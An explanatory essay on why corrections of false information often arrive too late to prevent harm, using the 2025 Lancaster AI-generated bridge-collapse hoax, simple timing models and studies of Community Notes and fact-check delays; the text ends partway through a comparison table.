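# When Corrections of False Information Arrive Too Late to Prevent Harm

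## What it means for a correction to arrive too late

A correction is any public statement, label, note or retraction showing that a claim is false. It arrives too late when people have already acted on the claim and cannot undo the action, or can undo it only with some loss. Investors may have sold shares, voters cast ballots, or residents fled their homes or attacked a neighbour, and learning the truth does not reverse what they did. The satirist Jonathan Swift described this problem in 1710, writing in The Examiner's *The Art of Political Lying* that a lie believed for a single hour has often "done its work". He compared the truth that follows to a doctor who finds an infallible medicine after the patient has died.

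### The Lancaster bridge hoax

At 23:23 on 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England. Its magnitude was first officially given as 3.3, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025); the British Geological Survey now lists it as 3.2. Houses shuddered, and some residents feared a disaster at the nearby Heysham nuclear power station. Soon afterwards, a picture on social media showed Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster, partly in ruins, although the earthquake had not damaged it.

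Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at about 00:30. It immediately suspended all services over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it, according to *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025). The engineers found nothing wrong, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. The suspension delayed thirty-two passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, and affected trains as far away as Scotland. A BBC reporter also visited the bridge and found it undamaged, and the BBC identified signs of AI generation after running the picture through a chatbot. The picture's creator remains unknown. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, described the origin as unverified and the use of AI as a suspicion.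 The British Transport Police knew of the incident but did not investigate.

The harm was small, mostly by luck. Few passengers travel at that hour, and the rail expert Tony Miles told the BBC that sleeper trains run slowly enough that they can make up some lost time.

Accounts differ on whether the picture fooled anyone at Network Rail. Wilkins wrote in *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax* that officials took it at face value. But the rail minister, Hendy (2025), told Parliament in *Railways*, a written answer, that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public. In such cases staff stop or caution trains and go to look, while also checking driver reports, CCTV and the sensors that monitor structures. A minister has reasons to defend the railway, but this version fits the timeline. If it is right, staff could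 have stopped trains without believing the picture, because they could not yet rule it out.

Naomi Owusu, who runs a digital publishing company, said that there needs to be a clear process for checking such images before anyone acts on them. This is sound advice for a newspaper about to print the picture, but a railway that followed it would have sent trains over a possibly broken bridge while the check went on. Network Rail chose the smaller of two possible losses by stopping trains, and it still lost an hour and a half of traffic to the hoax.

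### The order of events

The night at Lancaster breaks down into five moments, which recur in almost every case of a late correction.

| Moment | What happens | At Lancaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | The false claim becomes public | Between 23:23 and about 00:30 |
| Belief | Someone gives the claim enough weight to act on it | About 00:30 |
| Action | That person or organisation acts | Immediately afterwards |
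| Correction | Someone shows that the claim is false | Between 00:30 and about 02:00 |
| Correction reaches those who acted | They learn that the claim is false | By about 02:00 |

The *correction window* is the time from a false claim's release until a correction reaches the people who might act on it. Nobody knows exactly when the Lancaster picture was posted, but it was presented as earthquake damage, so it must have gone up after the earthquake. The window therefore lasted at least an hour and a half and at most a little over two and a half hours.

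A *committed action* is a step that someone takes because of a false claim and cannot undo, or cannot undo without loss, once the claim is corrected. Network Rail took such a step when it stopped the trains. It later restarted them, but it could not recover anyone's lost time or the night its engineers had spent on an inspection. CMS asked who should pay for such shutdowns and for refunds to passengers, a question that remains even when the correction is complete and everybody accepts it.

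To prevent the stop, somebody would have had to notice the picture, establish that the bridge was standing and tell Network Rail within about 66 minutes of the earthquake, in the middle of the night. The organisation best able to check did not know during that time that a check was needed, but it acted as soon as it knew. The correction came too late to prevent the first delay, but it did prevent further ones, and a faster inspection would have shortened the stop.

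Whether a correction is late depends on whether it arrives before the action it could have prevented, not only on how long it took. The Lancaster correction took less than three hours but still came after the decision that mattered. In November 2026 a false social media post warned of a major power cut in Britain on the 19th of that month. Full Fact's *Fake National Grid warning about ‘major blackout’ shared online* (2026) appeared on the 17th, with a denial from the National Grid. That was in time for anyone who would have changed their plans for the 19th, but too late for anyone who had already bought a generator.

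Some decisions have a fixed deadline, and a liar can release a false claim just before it. In *Deep Fakes*, an article on convincing AI-made video and audio, Chesney and Citron (2019) called these deadlines "decisional chokepoints", which they defined as "narrow windows of time during which irrevocable decisions are made". Their example is the draft in American professional sport, where teams take turns to choose new players. Just as the draft begins, a rival releases a compromising fake video of a leading prospect. Cautious teams choose somebody else, and by the time doubts about the video spread, the player has dropped several rounds and perhaps lost millions of dollars. Elections also have a fixed deadline. Only days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake falsely showed a candidate withdrawing from the race.

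At Lancaster, the urgency came from the content of the claim rather than a date in the calendar, because a collapsed bridge is a reason to stop trains immediately. Competition can also create urgency. When a false headline about American tariffs moved share prices in April 2025, traders who waited for confirmation risked trading at a worse price than those who didn't.

The last of the basic measures is *reach*, the share of the people exposed to a claim who also see its correction. Reach is easy to overlook in the Lancaster case because a single organisation made the decision and its own engineers discovered the truth, so every decision-maker who needed the correction got it. There is no count of how many members of the public saw the picture and never heard that the bridge was fine. Their ignorance did not affect the trains, but it would have mattered a great deal if the picture had prompted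 thousands of separate decisions instead of one.

### Fabrication, honest error and old news

The Lancaster picture was apparently *fabricated information*, meaning a claim, image, recording or document that somebody made up to look real. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* pointed out that a user can now upload a photograph, ask for the bridge to look as if it is falling down, and have the result in seconds. Disproving the Lancaster picture, however, required a site inspection.

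Many false claims do not start with a lie. Network Rail itself supplied an example after a train crash at Salisbury on 31 October 2021, when an early official statement and a leaked log entry led broadcasters to report an account that was wrong in at least five basic respects, the trade magazine RAIL (2021) complained. In other cases the material is genuine but the date is wrong. After a fatal train crash at Urda in Spain on 28 October 2026, people shared a video of passengers lurching about in a carriage as footage of the moments before the accident. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Moments Before 2026 Train Crash In Urda, Spain* (2026) traced it the next day to a February 2020 Facebook post about a different train.

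A single case can also involve more than one category. Five large British news organisations published pictures of earthquake damage in Afghanistan that were very likely made with AI, and removed them after Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) brought them to the editors' attention. If the pictures were made with AI, whoever made them fabricated them, while the news organisations apparently published them by mistake.

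Evidence about timing from one of these categories can apply to the others because the person who has to decide usually cannot tell them apart. A controller who hears at 00:30 that a bridge is down faces the same choice whether the report comes from a prankster, a confused caller or someone with an old photograph. Researchers who measure delay often don't separate the categories either. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours from the 2022 American midterm elections and did not try to determine anyone's intentions.

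Honest mistakes and deliberate fabrications follow the same sequence of events, but a fabricator can choose the worst possible moment, which an honest mistake hits only by chance. An organisation that has made a mistake also usually wants to correct it and knows where the claim came from, whereas a hoaxer has no reason to own up. Windows measured on honest errors are therefore, if anything, likely to be shorter than those for deliberate fabrications of the same kind.

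### Late, unseen or not accepted

A correction can fail because it comes after people have acted on the false information. It can also come in time but not reach the people who need it, or reach them without changing their minds. Much commentary on misinformation does not distinguish between these problems, although they have different remedies. Faster checking helps when corrections are late, and wider distribution helps when they don't reach people. Clearer explanations and more trusted messengers help when people don't accept a correction, but they would not have prevented the train delays at Carlisle Bridge.

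A correction may reach very few of the people who saw the false claim. Wack and colleagues cited research on the 2016 American election, in which fewer than 3% of the people exposed to an article containing misinformation also read the matching fact-check. Coverage was a further problem in their own study, where fact-checkers took up only 63 of the 135 rumours, leaving no professional fact-check to distribute for the other 72.

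Corrections reduce false beliefs in the people who receive them, but only partly. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* explains that people continue to rely on a claim in their reasoning after receiving its correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Researchers once worried that corrections could also strengthen false beliefs, a "backfire effect", but *Angry but Accurate* (2026), a study of users who push back against falsehoods on Twitter, noted that the broad version of this effect has largely failed to replicate.

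A Japanese case shows why it helps to distinguish the three failures. In autumn 2024, many users of the social network X spread the unfounded claim that people vaccinated against COVID-19 give off substances that harm those around them. Posts about it peaked at 2,660 on 3 October, just after a vaccination programme began. Three medical societies issued a joint denial, which national media reported on 21 October. Seki, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire*, found no sign that the denial backfired. Fewer people reposted material on either side afterwards, and the fall was steeper for posts endorsing the claim. Some supporters of the claim had stopped reposting and some previously silent people had begun to repost the denials, but committed believers had not changed sides.

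This is mildly encouraging as evidence that the denial persuaded people, though the design has no comparison group and interest in the subject was fading anyway. But the denial came 18 days after the peak, too late for anyone who had already avoided vaccinated relatives or skipped an appointment in early October. The repost counts can't show how many people did either.

These failures reinforce one another. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, people tend to avoid information that contradicts their beliefs and give it little attention when they see it. This habit makes corrections less likely both to reach people and to be accepted. Lateness can also reduce acceptance. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026), which examined online discussion of AI agents, cited evidence that later corrections can change fewer minds than earlier ones, and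 suggested that late evidence has to compete with an account that participants have already accepted.

A correction that everyone sees and believes can still be useless if it arrives too late, and experiments on persuasion are poorly suited to detect this. When participants read a false claim and its correction in one sitting, they all see the correction within minutes, and usually nothing is at stake in between. Wack and colleagues similarly complained that studies often test fact-checks under ideal conditions and leave out whether people see them and when. The usual picture of disinformation adds to this neglect of timing. In *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, a comment on the Lancaster case, Oxley observed that people tend to think of disinformation as long and complex political campaigns. Persuasion and reach deserve most of the attention in a long campaign, where belief builds up over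 months, but a hoax that stops trains may need only an hour to do its harm.

It remains to be measured how long correction windows in markets, elections and emergencies are compared with the time people take to act. Developers and users of AI systems that take actions themselves, such as moving money or changing files, often rely on after-the-fact oversight, which looks for errors through logs, reports or audits. An error by such a system can lead to a committed action before anyone finds it, even if no one has lied or been misled. Whether this kind of oversight has the same weakness as a late correction depends on how quickly the harm builds up and how much of it people can reverse.

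## A simple model of how delay turns into harm

How much good a late correction can still do depends mainly on how far the claim has already travelled. Let F(t) be the share of a claim's eventual audience that it has reached by time t, and let e be the fraction by which a correction cuts the claim's later spread. A correction that arrives at time T can affect only the audience still to come, which is 1 − F(T). It therefore prevents this share of the total spread:

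e(1 − F(T))

*Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) provides realistic values for the model. It covers Community Notes, which are short corrections that appear under a post on X once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. A note reduced later retweets by about 49%. Comparable posts without a note received half of their retweets within 5 hours and 80% within 16 hours. Retweets are a proxy for audience here.

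| Correction arrives | Spread already complete | Prevented if e = 0.49 | Prevented if e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| After 5 hours | 50% | about 25% | 50% |
| After 16 hours | 80% | about 10% | 20% |

The last column shows the effect of delay alone. After 16 hours, even a correction that stopped all further sharing would prevent only a fifth of the spread. Such delays are normal. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life.

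The formula is an approximation and can err in either direction. Renault and colleagues estimated that notes cut total retweets by at least 16%, not 10%, because notes arrive sooner on widely seen posts. But e shrinks with delay. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that notes cut later reposts by about 50% if they appeared within 12 hours but by only 6% if they took more than 47 hours. The value of e also depends on what is counted, since notes cut later reposts by 46% on average but later views by only 13.5%. With e = 0.135, a correction after 5 hours prevents about 7% of views, although people who see the post after that can also see the note.

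### What models of spreading add

A correction can reduce the total spread of a post by more than it reduces each reader's sharing, because someone who decides not to share the post also keeps it from people who would have seen it through them. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model to 454 bursts of misinformation on Twitter around the 2020 American election. In a simulation where everyone shared 10% less from the start, total posts fell by 26%. An experiment that measures only individual readers' behavior can therefore underestimate how much a correction reduces total spread.

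They also simulated removing every post about a false claim, which amounts to e = 1. Removal after 30 minutes prevented 94% of posts, and removal after four hours prevented 56%. F is therefore about 0.06 at 30 minutes and 0.44 at four hours, close to the half that Renault and colleagues measured at five hours. This is some evidence that the curve is roughly right for Twitter. The benefits fall sharply if the platform acts on only some of the claims.

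In the same work, a "virality circuit breaker" that reduced virality by 10% after four hours prevented 45% of posts, nearly as many as outright removal. The number of posts falls by much more than 10% because virality is inside an exponential in this model and the reduction applies again at every five-minute step. The result therefore doesn't show that slightly reducing a post's visibility is almost as good as deleting it.

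The formula also leaves out the lead time that some corrections need. In *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021) modelled the spread of the false claim that 5G phone networks caused or worsened COVID-19. They used a standard epidemic model, which divides people into those who might catch the rumour, those spreading it and those who have dropped it. Once fact-checking begins, it moves a fixed share of the first group straight to the third each week, up to about 5%. Without fact-checking, 77% of the susceptible people eventually spread the rumour. With the strongest fact-checking, 16% did if it began after two weeks and 43% if it began after six. Fact-checking that began only two weeks before the peak had almost no effect.

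According to the formula, waiting from week two to week six should have made little difference. The model's estimated parameters imply that only about 3% of the eventual spreaders had posted by week six, so nearly all the spread was still preventable in principle. The delay mattered anyway because this kind of fact-checking protects people gradually and has to reach them before an exponentially growing rumour does. Timing mattered much less for deleting posts, with 54% of susceptible people spreading the rumour if deletion began after two weeks and 55% if it began after six. Deletion acts on people who are already spreading the claim, and there are few of them in the early weeks. These are simulations of a single rumour, based on hashtag counts, and the strength of the fact-checking was a guess. The general point about lead time seems sound, but the percentages could easily be wrong. Chance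 matters too, and *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) adds random shocks to a similar model with a built-in delay.

It can also be unclear which correction should set T. After the earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011, gas tanks exploded near Tokyo and a rumour spread on Twitter that harmful chemicals would fall with the rain. Takayasu, Sato and colleagues (2015), in *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, found that the first correction appeared after 90 minutes and did not stop the rumour from growing. About 21 hours after the rumour began, the city hall of Urayasu, near the tanks, posted a denial to some 15,000 followers. People retweeted it 21,204 times and the rumour soon died out. Some of that decline may have happened without the denial, because corrections were already about as common as rumour posts. Still,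 using the first correction to set T would give a delay of 90 minutes and a very misleading estimate of how much spread it prevented.

### From audience to action

Most people who see a false claim do nothing about it, so audience is a poor measure of harm. A better one counts committed actions. Let A(t) be the share of these actions that people have taken by time t, out of all those that the claim would eventually cause. Let r be the share of the loss from a completed action that people can recover once they learn the truth. If every action does equal harm, a correction at time T saves this share of the total loss:

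e(1 − A(T)) + rA(T)

The first term is the loss from actions the correction prevents, where e is now the fraction of later actions it stops. The second term is the loss people recover from actions they have already taken.

Automated trading shows what happens when action follows almost at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that trading programs have made 95% of the trades that a false headline will ever cause by the time a correction appears ten minutes later. If e is again 0.49 and nobody can reverse a trade, the correction saves about 2.5% of the loss. If people can recover 30% of the loss on completed trades, it saves about 31%, nearly all of it through recovery. Cutting the delay from ten minutes to five would make little difference if the programs had finished most of their trading in the first minute. In such cases it's more useful to make actions reversible, or to slow them down,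 than to speed up the correction. (Research on learning systems also studies the extreme case, r = 0, where a single error can do damage that no later learning repairs.)

Votes follow a different pattern because they are tied to a date. If everyone votes on election day, A(t) stays at zero until that day and then jumps to 1. A correction is fully effective if it arrives before the vote and useless afterwards, since nobody can take back a ballot. The delay therefore matters only if it is longer than the time left before the vote. Suppose fact-checkers need four days to disprove a forged recording. If the recording appears three weeks before the election, the correction arrives 17 days before the vote and the delay is harmless. If it appears two days before the election, the correction arrives two days after the vote.

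"Harmless" here assumes that the correction has time to spread and that voters who see it drop the false belief completely. Early and postal voting also weaken the contrast, because people then vote over several weeks and A(t) rises in steps.

People also differ in how long they take to act. *Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (2022) gives each person in a network a window between first hearing a claim and deciding whether to adopt it. Someone who reads the linked article before reacting has a longer window than someone who reacts to the headline. The truth can therefore reach a person after the falsehood and still prevent a bad decision, but after a certain point its effect drops sharply. Making people pause for an hour can prevent as much harm as delivering a correction an hour sooner.

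### Why people act on unchecked reports

If waiting would let a correction arrive, it may seem careless to act on a report that nobody has checked. Often it is perfectly rational. Let C be the cost of responding to a warning that turns out to be false, and L the extra loss from ignoring a warning that turns out to be true. If p is the probability that the warning is true, responding costs (1 − p)C on average through needless responses, while ignoring it costs pL on average. Responding is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

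p > C/(C + L)

If a needless response costs £10,000 and a disaster costs £10 million, the threshold for responding is 10,000 divided by 10,010,000, or about 0.1%. A sensible manager should therefore respond even to a warning that is 99.8% likely to be false. This is why a railway can reasonably stop its trains over a dubious picture of a broken bridge, as happened at Lancaster.

A forger can exploit the threshold, because a fake only has to make the manager think there is slightly more than one chance in a thousand that it is real, even if it convinces no one. Better detection software helps only if it can lower the probability below that level, which a tool that is right 95% of the time usually can't do on its own.

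Repeated hoaxes make things worse. At the threshold, there are 1,000 false warnings for every true one. Responding to the false ones costs 1,000 × £10,000, or £10 million, which is as much as the disaster would cost. If hoaxes become more frequent than this, it becomes rational to ignore warnings of this kind, and the disaster will do its full damage when a warning is true.

There is usually a third option: check first and respond only if the warning proves true. Let k be the cost of the check and W the extra damage a real disaster does during it. Checking first costs k + pW on average, compared with (1 − p)C for responding at once. Suppose p is 1% and an immediate response costs £9,900 on average. If a real disaster would do a tenth of its damage during the check, W is £1 million and pW alone is £10,000, so it is better to respond immediately. If a faster check cuts W to £100,000, pW falls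 to £1,000, and checking first is better as long as the check costs less than £8,900. Advice to verify before acting is therefore good only when a fast enough check is available.

### Faster alarms and more false alarms

Whoever issues corrections must also decide how much evidence to collect before raising the alarm. Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection. A monitor watches a series of observations that follow a normal pattern until, at some unknown moment, the pattern changes. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. A *false alarm* is one raised when nothing has changed.

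In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose a reading normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises its average to 1. The monitor adds each reading minus 0.5 to the score, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. Before the fault, the score tends to fall back to zero. After the fault, it climbs by 0.5 per reading on average, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a set level.

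Gary Lorden, whose early work on such problems grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, worked out in 1971 how fast any such method can be. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, Lorden judged a method by its worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable run of observations before it. Let γ be the mean number of observations between false alarms, and I the average information that each observation gives about the change once it has happened. The shortest achievable delay is then roughly

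log(γ)/I

where log is the natural logarithm. CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. The logarithm appears because normal data sometimes look like a fault by chance, and long misleading runs are exponentially rarer than short ones. Each additional unit of evidence that the monitor requires makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer.

In the example above, I is exactly 0.5. A monitor that gives one false alarm per 1,000 observations has a minimum delay of 6.9/0.5, or about 14 observations. For a monitor that gives one per 1,000,000, the minimum is 13.8/0.5, or about 28. If readings come once a minute, the first monitor catches the fault in about 14 minutes and gives a false alarm every 17 hours, while the second takes 28 minutes and gives a false alarm about once in two years.

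Doubling the delay to make false alarms a thousand times rarer is worthwhile for a slow-moving fault, and it may be necessary for a large system. A platform that watches 10,000 posts at once, with γ = 1,000 for each, gets about ten false alarms every time it takes a reading. But posts keep spreading during the extra delay. Suppose the platform counts user complaints about each post every 20 minutes and each count carries 0.5 units of information. The looser setting gives an alarm after 4 hours and 40 minutes, when a typical post has had almost half of its retweets. The stricter setting takes 9 hours and 20 minutes, by which time the post has had between 50% and 80% of them. Someone must still check the claim and write a correction after the alarm.

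The delay depends more on information than on the false-alarm setting. Halving I doubles the delay, whereas γ must be squared to have the same effect. A forger who makes a fake harder to tell from the real thing therefore lengthens the delay. As I approaches zero, the delay grows without limit, whatever the threshold. The remedy is a different kind of evidence, such as a sensor on the bridge instead of a closer look at the picture.

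Real detectors can be much slower than the limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has begun to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Invented passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so the alarm often came when little of the passage was left to stop. The delay was this long mainly because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information available in the data.

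### What the model leaves out

The formulas describe a claim that spreads once, in one place. People meet the same claim repeatedly, but F(t) counts only the first time. Rumours also return. Kauk and colleagues cite research in which false political rumours on Twitter peaked 3.3 times on average, and the 5G rumour came back in smaller bursts in June and July 2020. Each return can reach new people who never saw the original correction and remind others of a claim they had half forgotten.

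Copies on other platforms cause a similar problem, because correcting one post does not correct copies elsewhere. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) matched claims that had received notes on X with Bluesky posts making the same claims. Some of the Bluesky posts appeared before any note was available on X, so even a system that instantly copied notes between platforms would have had no note to attach at first. An estimate of e from a single platform is therefore likely to be too high for the claim as a whole.

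Corrections can also cause harm. In simulations reported in *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021), spreading corrective tweets more widely reduced the number of people who saw only the misinformation but increased sales, the simulations' measure of disruption. A plausible explanation is that someone who reads "there is no shortage, please don't panic" may buy early because they expect others to panic. In the notation used here, e would be negative for some actions even though the correction reduced false belief.

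The model's most serious omission is that forgers choose when to release a claim. Releasing a fabrication on the eve of a vote leaves little time for scrutiny, but if every forger did this, voters would learn to ignore anything that appeared then. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models this choice as a game between voters and a sender who may obtain a scandal, real or fake. Early release makes the scandal more credible, because it suggests that the sender does not fear investigation, but it also gives voters more time to discover a fake. In equilibrium, senders release real scandals immediately and tend to delay fake ones. Voters still cannot dismiss every late scandal, because some real ones are only discovered late.

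The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Among 15 scandals involving American presidents in their first terms between 1977 and 2008, the fake ones clustered near the election. The difference in timing between fake and real scandals was not statistically significant over the whole term (p = 0.114). It was significant in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but that comparison includes only ten scandals. "Fake" also covers allegations that investigators later rejected, which were not necessarily fabricated.

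In the model by Gratton and colleagues, senders release fake scandals less often when voters learn the truth more quickly, a benefit that e(1 − F(T)) does not include. But they also release them closer to the vote. Cutting a four-day delay to two days would protect voters from a fake released three days before an election, unless the forger knew about the shorter delay and waited another two days.

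## How long corrections take on social media

Four days is a realistic delay for a professional fact-check. Wack and colleagues measured the delay for 135 rumours they followed on Twitter around the 2022 American midterm elections. Their list came from researchers who had watched the platform in real time, because fact-checkers' archives contain only claims that have been checked. Two members of the team then searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour, kept those from outlets that a media-rating site considers credible and unbiased, and recorded when the first one came out.

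Fact-checkers covered 47% of the rumours. For these, the median time from first post to first fact-check was four days, and about a third took over a week. The median delay from a rumour's peak was three days. On average, 79% of the posts about a rumour appeared before the first fact-check. Estimates from the mid-2010s put the lag at 10 to 20 hours, but fact-checkers haven't necessarily become slower. The measured lag depends heavily on the starting point, and Wack and colleagues measured from the earliest post they could find, which may have appeared long before anyone outside a small circle had heard the rumour.

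Fact-checkers also missed many of the rumours that could have affected votes. They checked all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting. They covered 58% of the rumours that began after the election and 37% of those that began before it. A rumour that officials are turning people away might keep somebody at home, while one about strange totals comes too late to change anyone's vote. Wack and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of disproving first-person accounts of trouble at a polling station. How widely a rumour had spread made little difference to whether it was checked.

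Only 1.2% of posts about the checked rumours linked to a fact-check (12,510 posts, against 1,045,373 that did not). Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about right-leaning rumours but only 10% of the posts sharing fact-checks of those rumours. These figures count posts, not readers. The 1.2% also excludes replies that said "this is false" without a link, so corrections of all kinds were more common than that.

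### From request to visible note

Community Notes puts the correction on the post itself, so anyone who sees the post after the note appears can see both. This mostly solves the problem of getting the correction to later readers, but it doesn't help people who have already scrolled past. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring software, and most research on delays uses these public data.

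The process often begins when a user who doubts a post requests a note, but contributors can also write one without a request. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025), a contributor needs a verified phone number and at least six months on the platform, and has to rate other people's notes for a while before writing any. The writer submits a short text, usually with links to sources. At this stage only other contributors can see it.

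Those contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and gives a high score only to notes that people with opposing viewpoints find helpful. A note that fifty people like can still remain hidden if those people usually agree with one another. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

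Once the score passes a threshold, everyone can see the note under the post. Later ratings can still remove it until its status locks after two weeks. Slaughter and colleagues mention that X has also begun to attach existing notes automatically to other posts with the same image or link. This could remove most of the delay for exact copies.

Until recently, most of the delay came before anyone had written a note. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study by a university team based mainly in Singapore, covers 30,791 English-language notes on health posts from the start of the program to August 2025. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the median time from that note to a first verdict of helpful or not helpful was another 7.2 hours. The slowest tenth of first notes took more than 49 hours, and the slowest tenth of verdicts took more than 76. The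 study gives a total of 17.6 hours, which equals the sum of the two medians. This total may be only approximate, because adding the medians of two stages does not generally give the median total time.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a similar division for notes on all topics. The median time from a post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the median time from writing a note to its reaching helpful status was 6.2 hours. The longer after the post a contributor wrote a note, the longer the note took to reach that status and the less likely it was to reach it at all. A plausible reason is that fewer people look at an old post, so fewer raters come across the note.

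### Why a 46% reduction becomes 12%

Notes discourage sharing quite well once they appear. Renault and colleagues, at Université Paris 1 and HEC Paris, studied notes from December 2022 to December 2023. They compared 575 tweets whose notes had just passed the threshold for being shown to readers with 711 whose notes had just missed it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. Notes reduced later retweets by 49%, but reduced retweets over the whole life of the tweets by only 16%, because they took 15.5 hours to appear on average.

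Slaughter and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Stanford, found an even larger gap. Reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared, but by only 11.6% when reposts from before the note were included. The researchers followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023, recording each post's engagement counts every five minutes. Notes became visible on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these posts with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without visible notes that had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They used the control's later growth to estimate what would have happened without the note.

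The two percentages describe the same effect with different denominators. The average post received 1,975 reposts with a note and would have received 2,234 without one, so the note prevented 259. That is 11.6% of all 2,234 reposts, and 46.1% of the roughly 562 that the published figures imply were still to come when the note appeared. About three-quarters of the reposts had therefore happened before the note. In the formula e(1 − F(T)), e is 46.1% and the whole expression is 11.6%.

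Slaughter and colleagues also divided the posts into four equal groups by how quickly each post received its note. The last column below comes from dividing the total reduction by the later reduction.

| Note appeared after | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts | Reposts still to come (implied) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 28% |
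| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

In the first two days, delay makes a note less effective mainly because fewer people are left to see it, and only slightly because it becomes less persuasive. Notes in the third group still prevented more than a third of later reposts, but there were few left to prevent. Even the fastest quarter of notes prevented only a quarter of all reposts. Speed may not explain all of the differences between the groups, since posts that get quick notes could be more popular or more blatantly false.

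Very late notes can also draw attention to a post that has nearly stopped spreading. In the slowest group, later views were 13.6% higher than expected from the control and replies were 27% higher, though reposts still fell slightly. Across all noted posts, total views fell by only 5.5%. Notes can therefore be expected to reduce the number of people who see a false claim by about half as much as the repost figures suggest.

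Notes had some of their largest effects on posts where contributors had raised concerns about altered media. They also cut later reposts by 50.7% on posts with a single image, compared with 37.9% on posts with only text. These are also associations, but they suggest that notes are no weaker against visual fakes than against false text.

A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), examined 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and estimated that notes reduced later reposts by 62%. The French study's three authors also worked on this one, so the two aren't fully independent. This figure is probably higher because the study covers a longer period. The estimated effect rose from about 25% in the first month to about 70% at the end. For March to June 2023, the monthly estimates were between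 46% and 55%, close to what Slaughter and colleagues found for the same months.

Notes may thus have become more effective, but delay still limits their effect. A note that appears after 16 hours and prevents 70% of later reposts prevents only about 14% of all reposts. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours.

People also delete their posts more often after a note appears. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, 17.3% of posts with visible notes disappeared, compared with 9.8% of posts without them. Renault and colleagues could not obtain the retweet history of deleted tweets, so their 16% figure leaves out the benefit from deletions. A deletion after 15 hours, like a note after 15 hours, comes too late for people who have already seen the post.

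The studies largely agree on how fast posts spread. Chuai and colleagues found that posts received half of their reposts within 5.75 hours if they had no visible note and 6.25 hours if they had one, counting only the first 36 hours. The French study's figure was similar, at 5 hours. Wack and colleagues cite a much shorter estimate, that the median post on X loses its information value within 80 minutes. These figures can all be right, because most posts get little attention, while posts that receive notes are unusually popular. A correction to a post that few people share would have to be extremely fast, but it would also matter less.

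### Why published delays disagree

Published figures for the delay of a Community Note range from six hours to two weeks. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports a median of 15.6 hours for English-language posts with visible notes. All three work for ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports medians of about six hours. It comes from R Street, a think tank that uses the results to argue against European-style rules on content moderation.

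| Source | Period | Time measured | Median (hours) | Mean (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renault and colleagues | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | Post to visible note | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Chuai and colleagues | Oct 2022 – June 2024 | Post to visible note | 18.1 | 61.4 |
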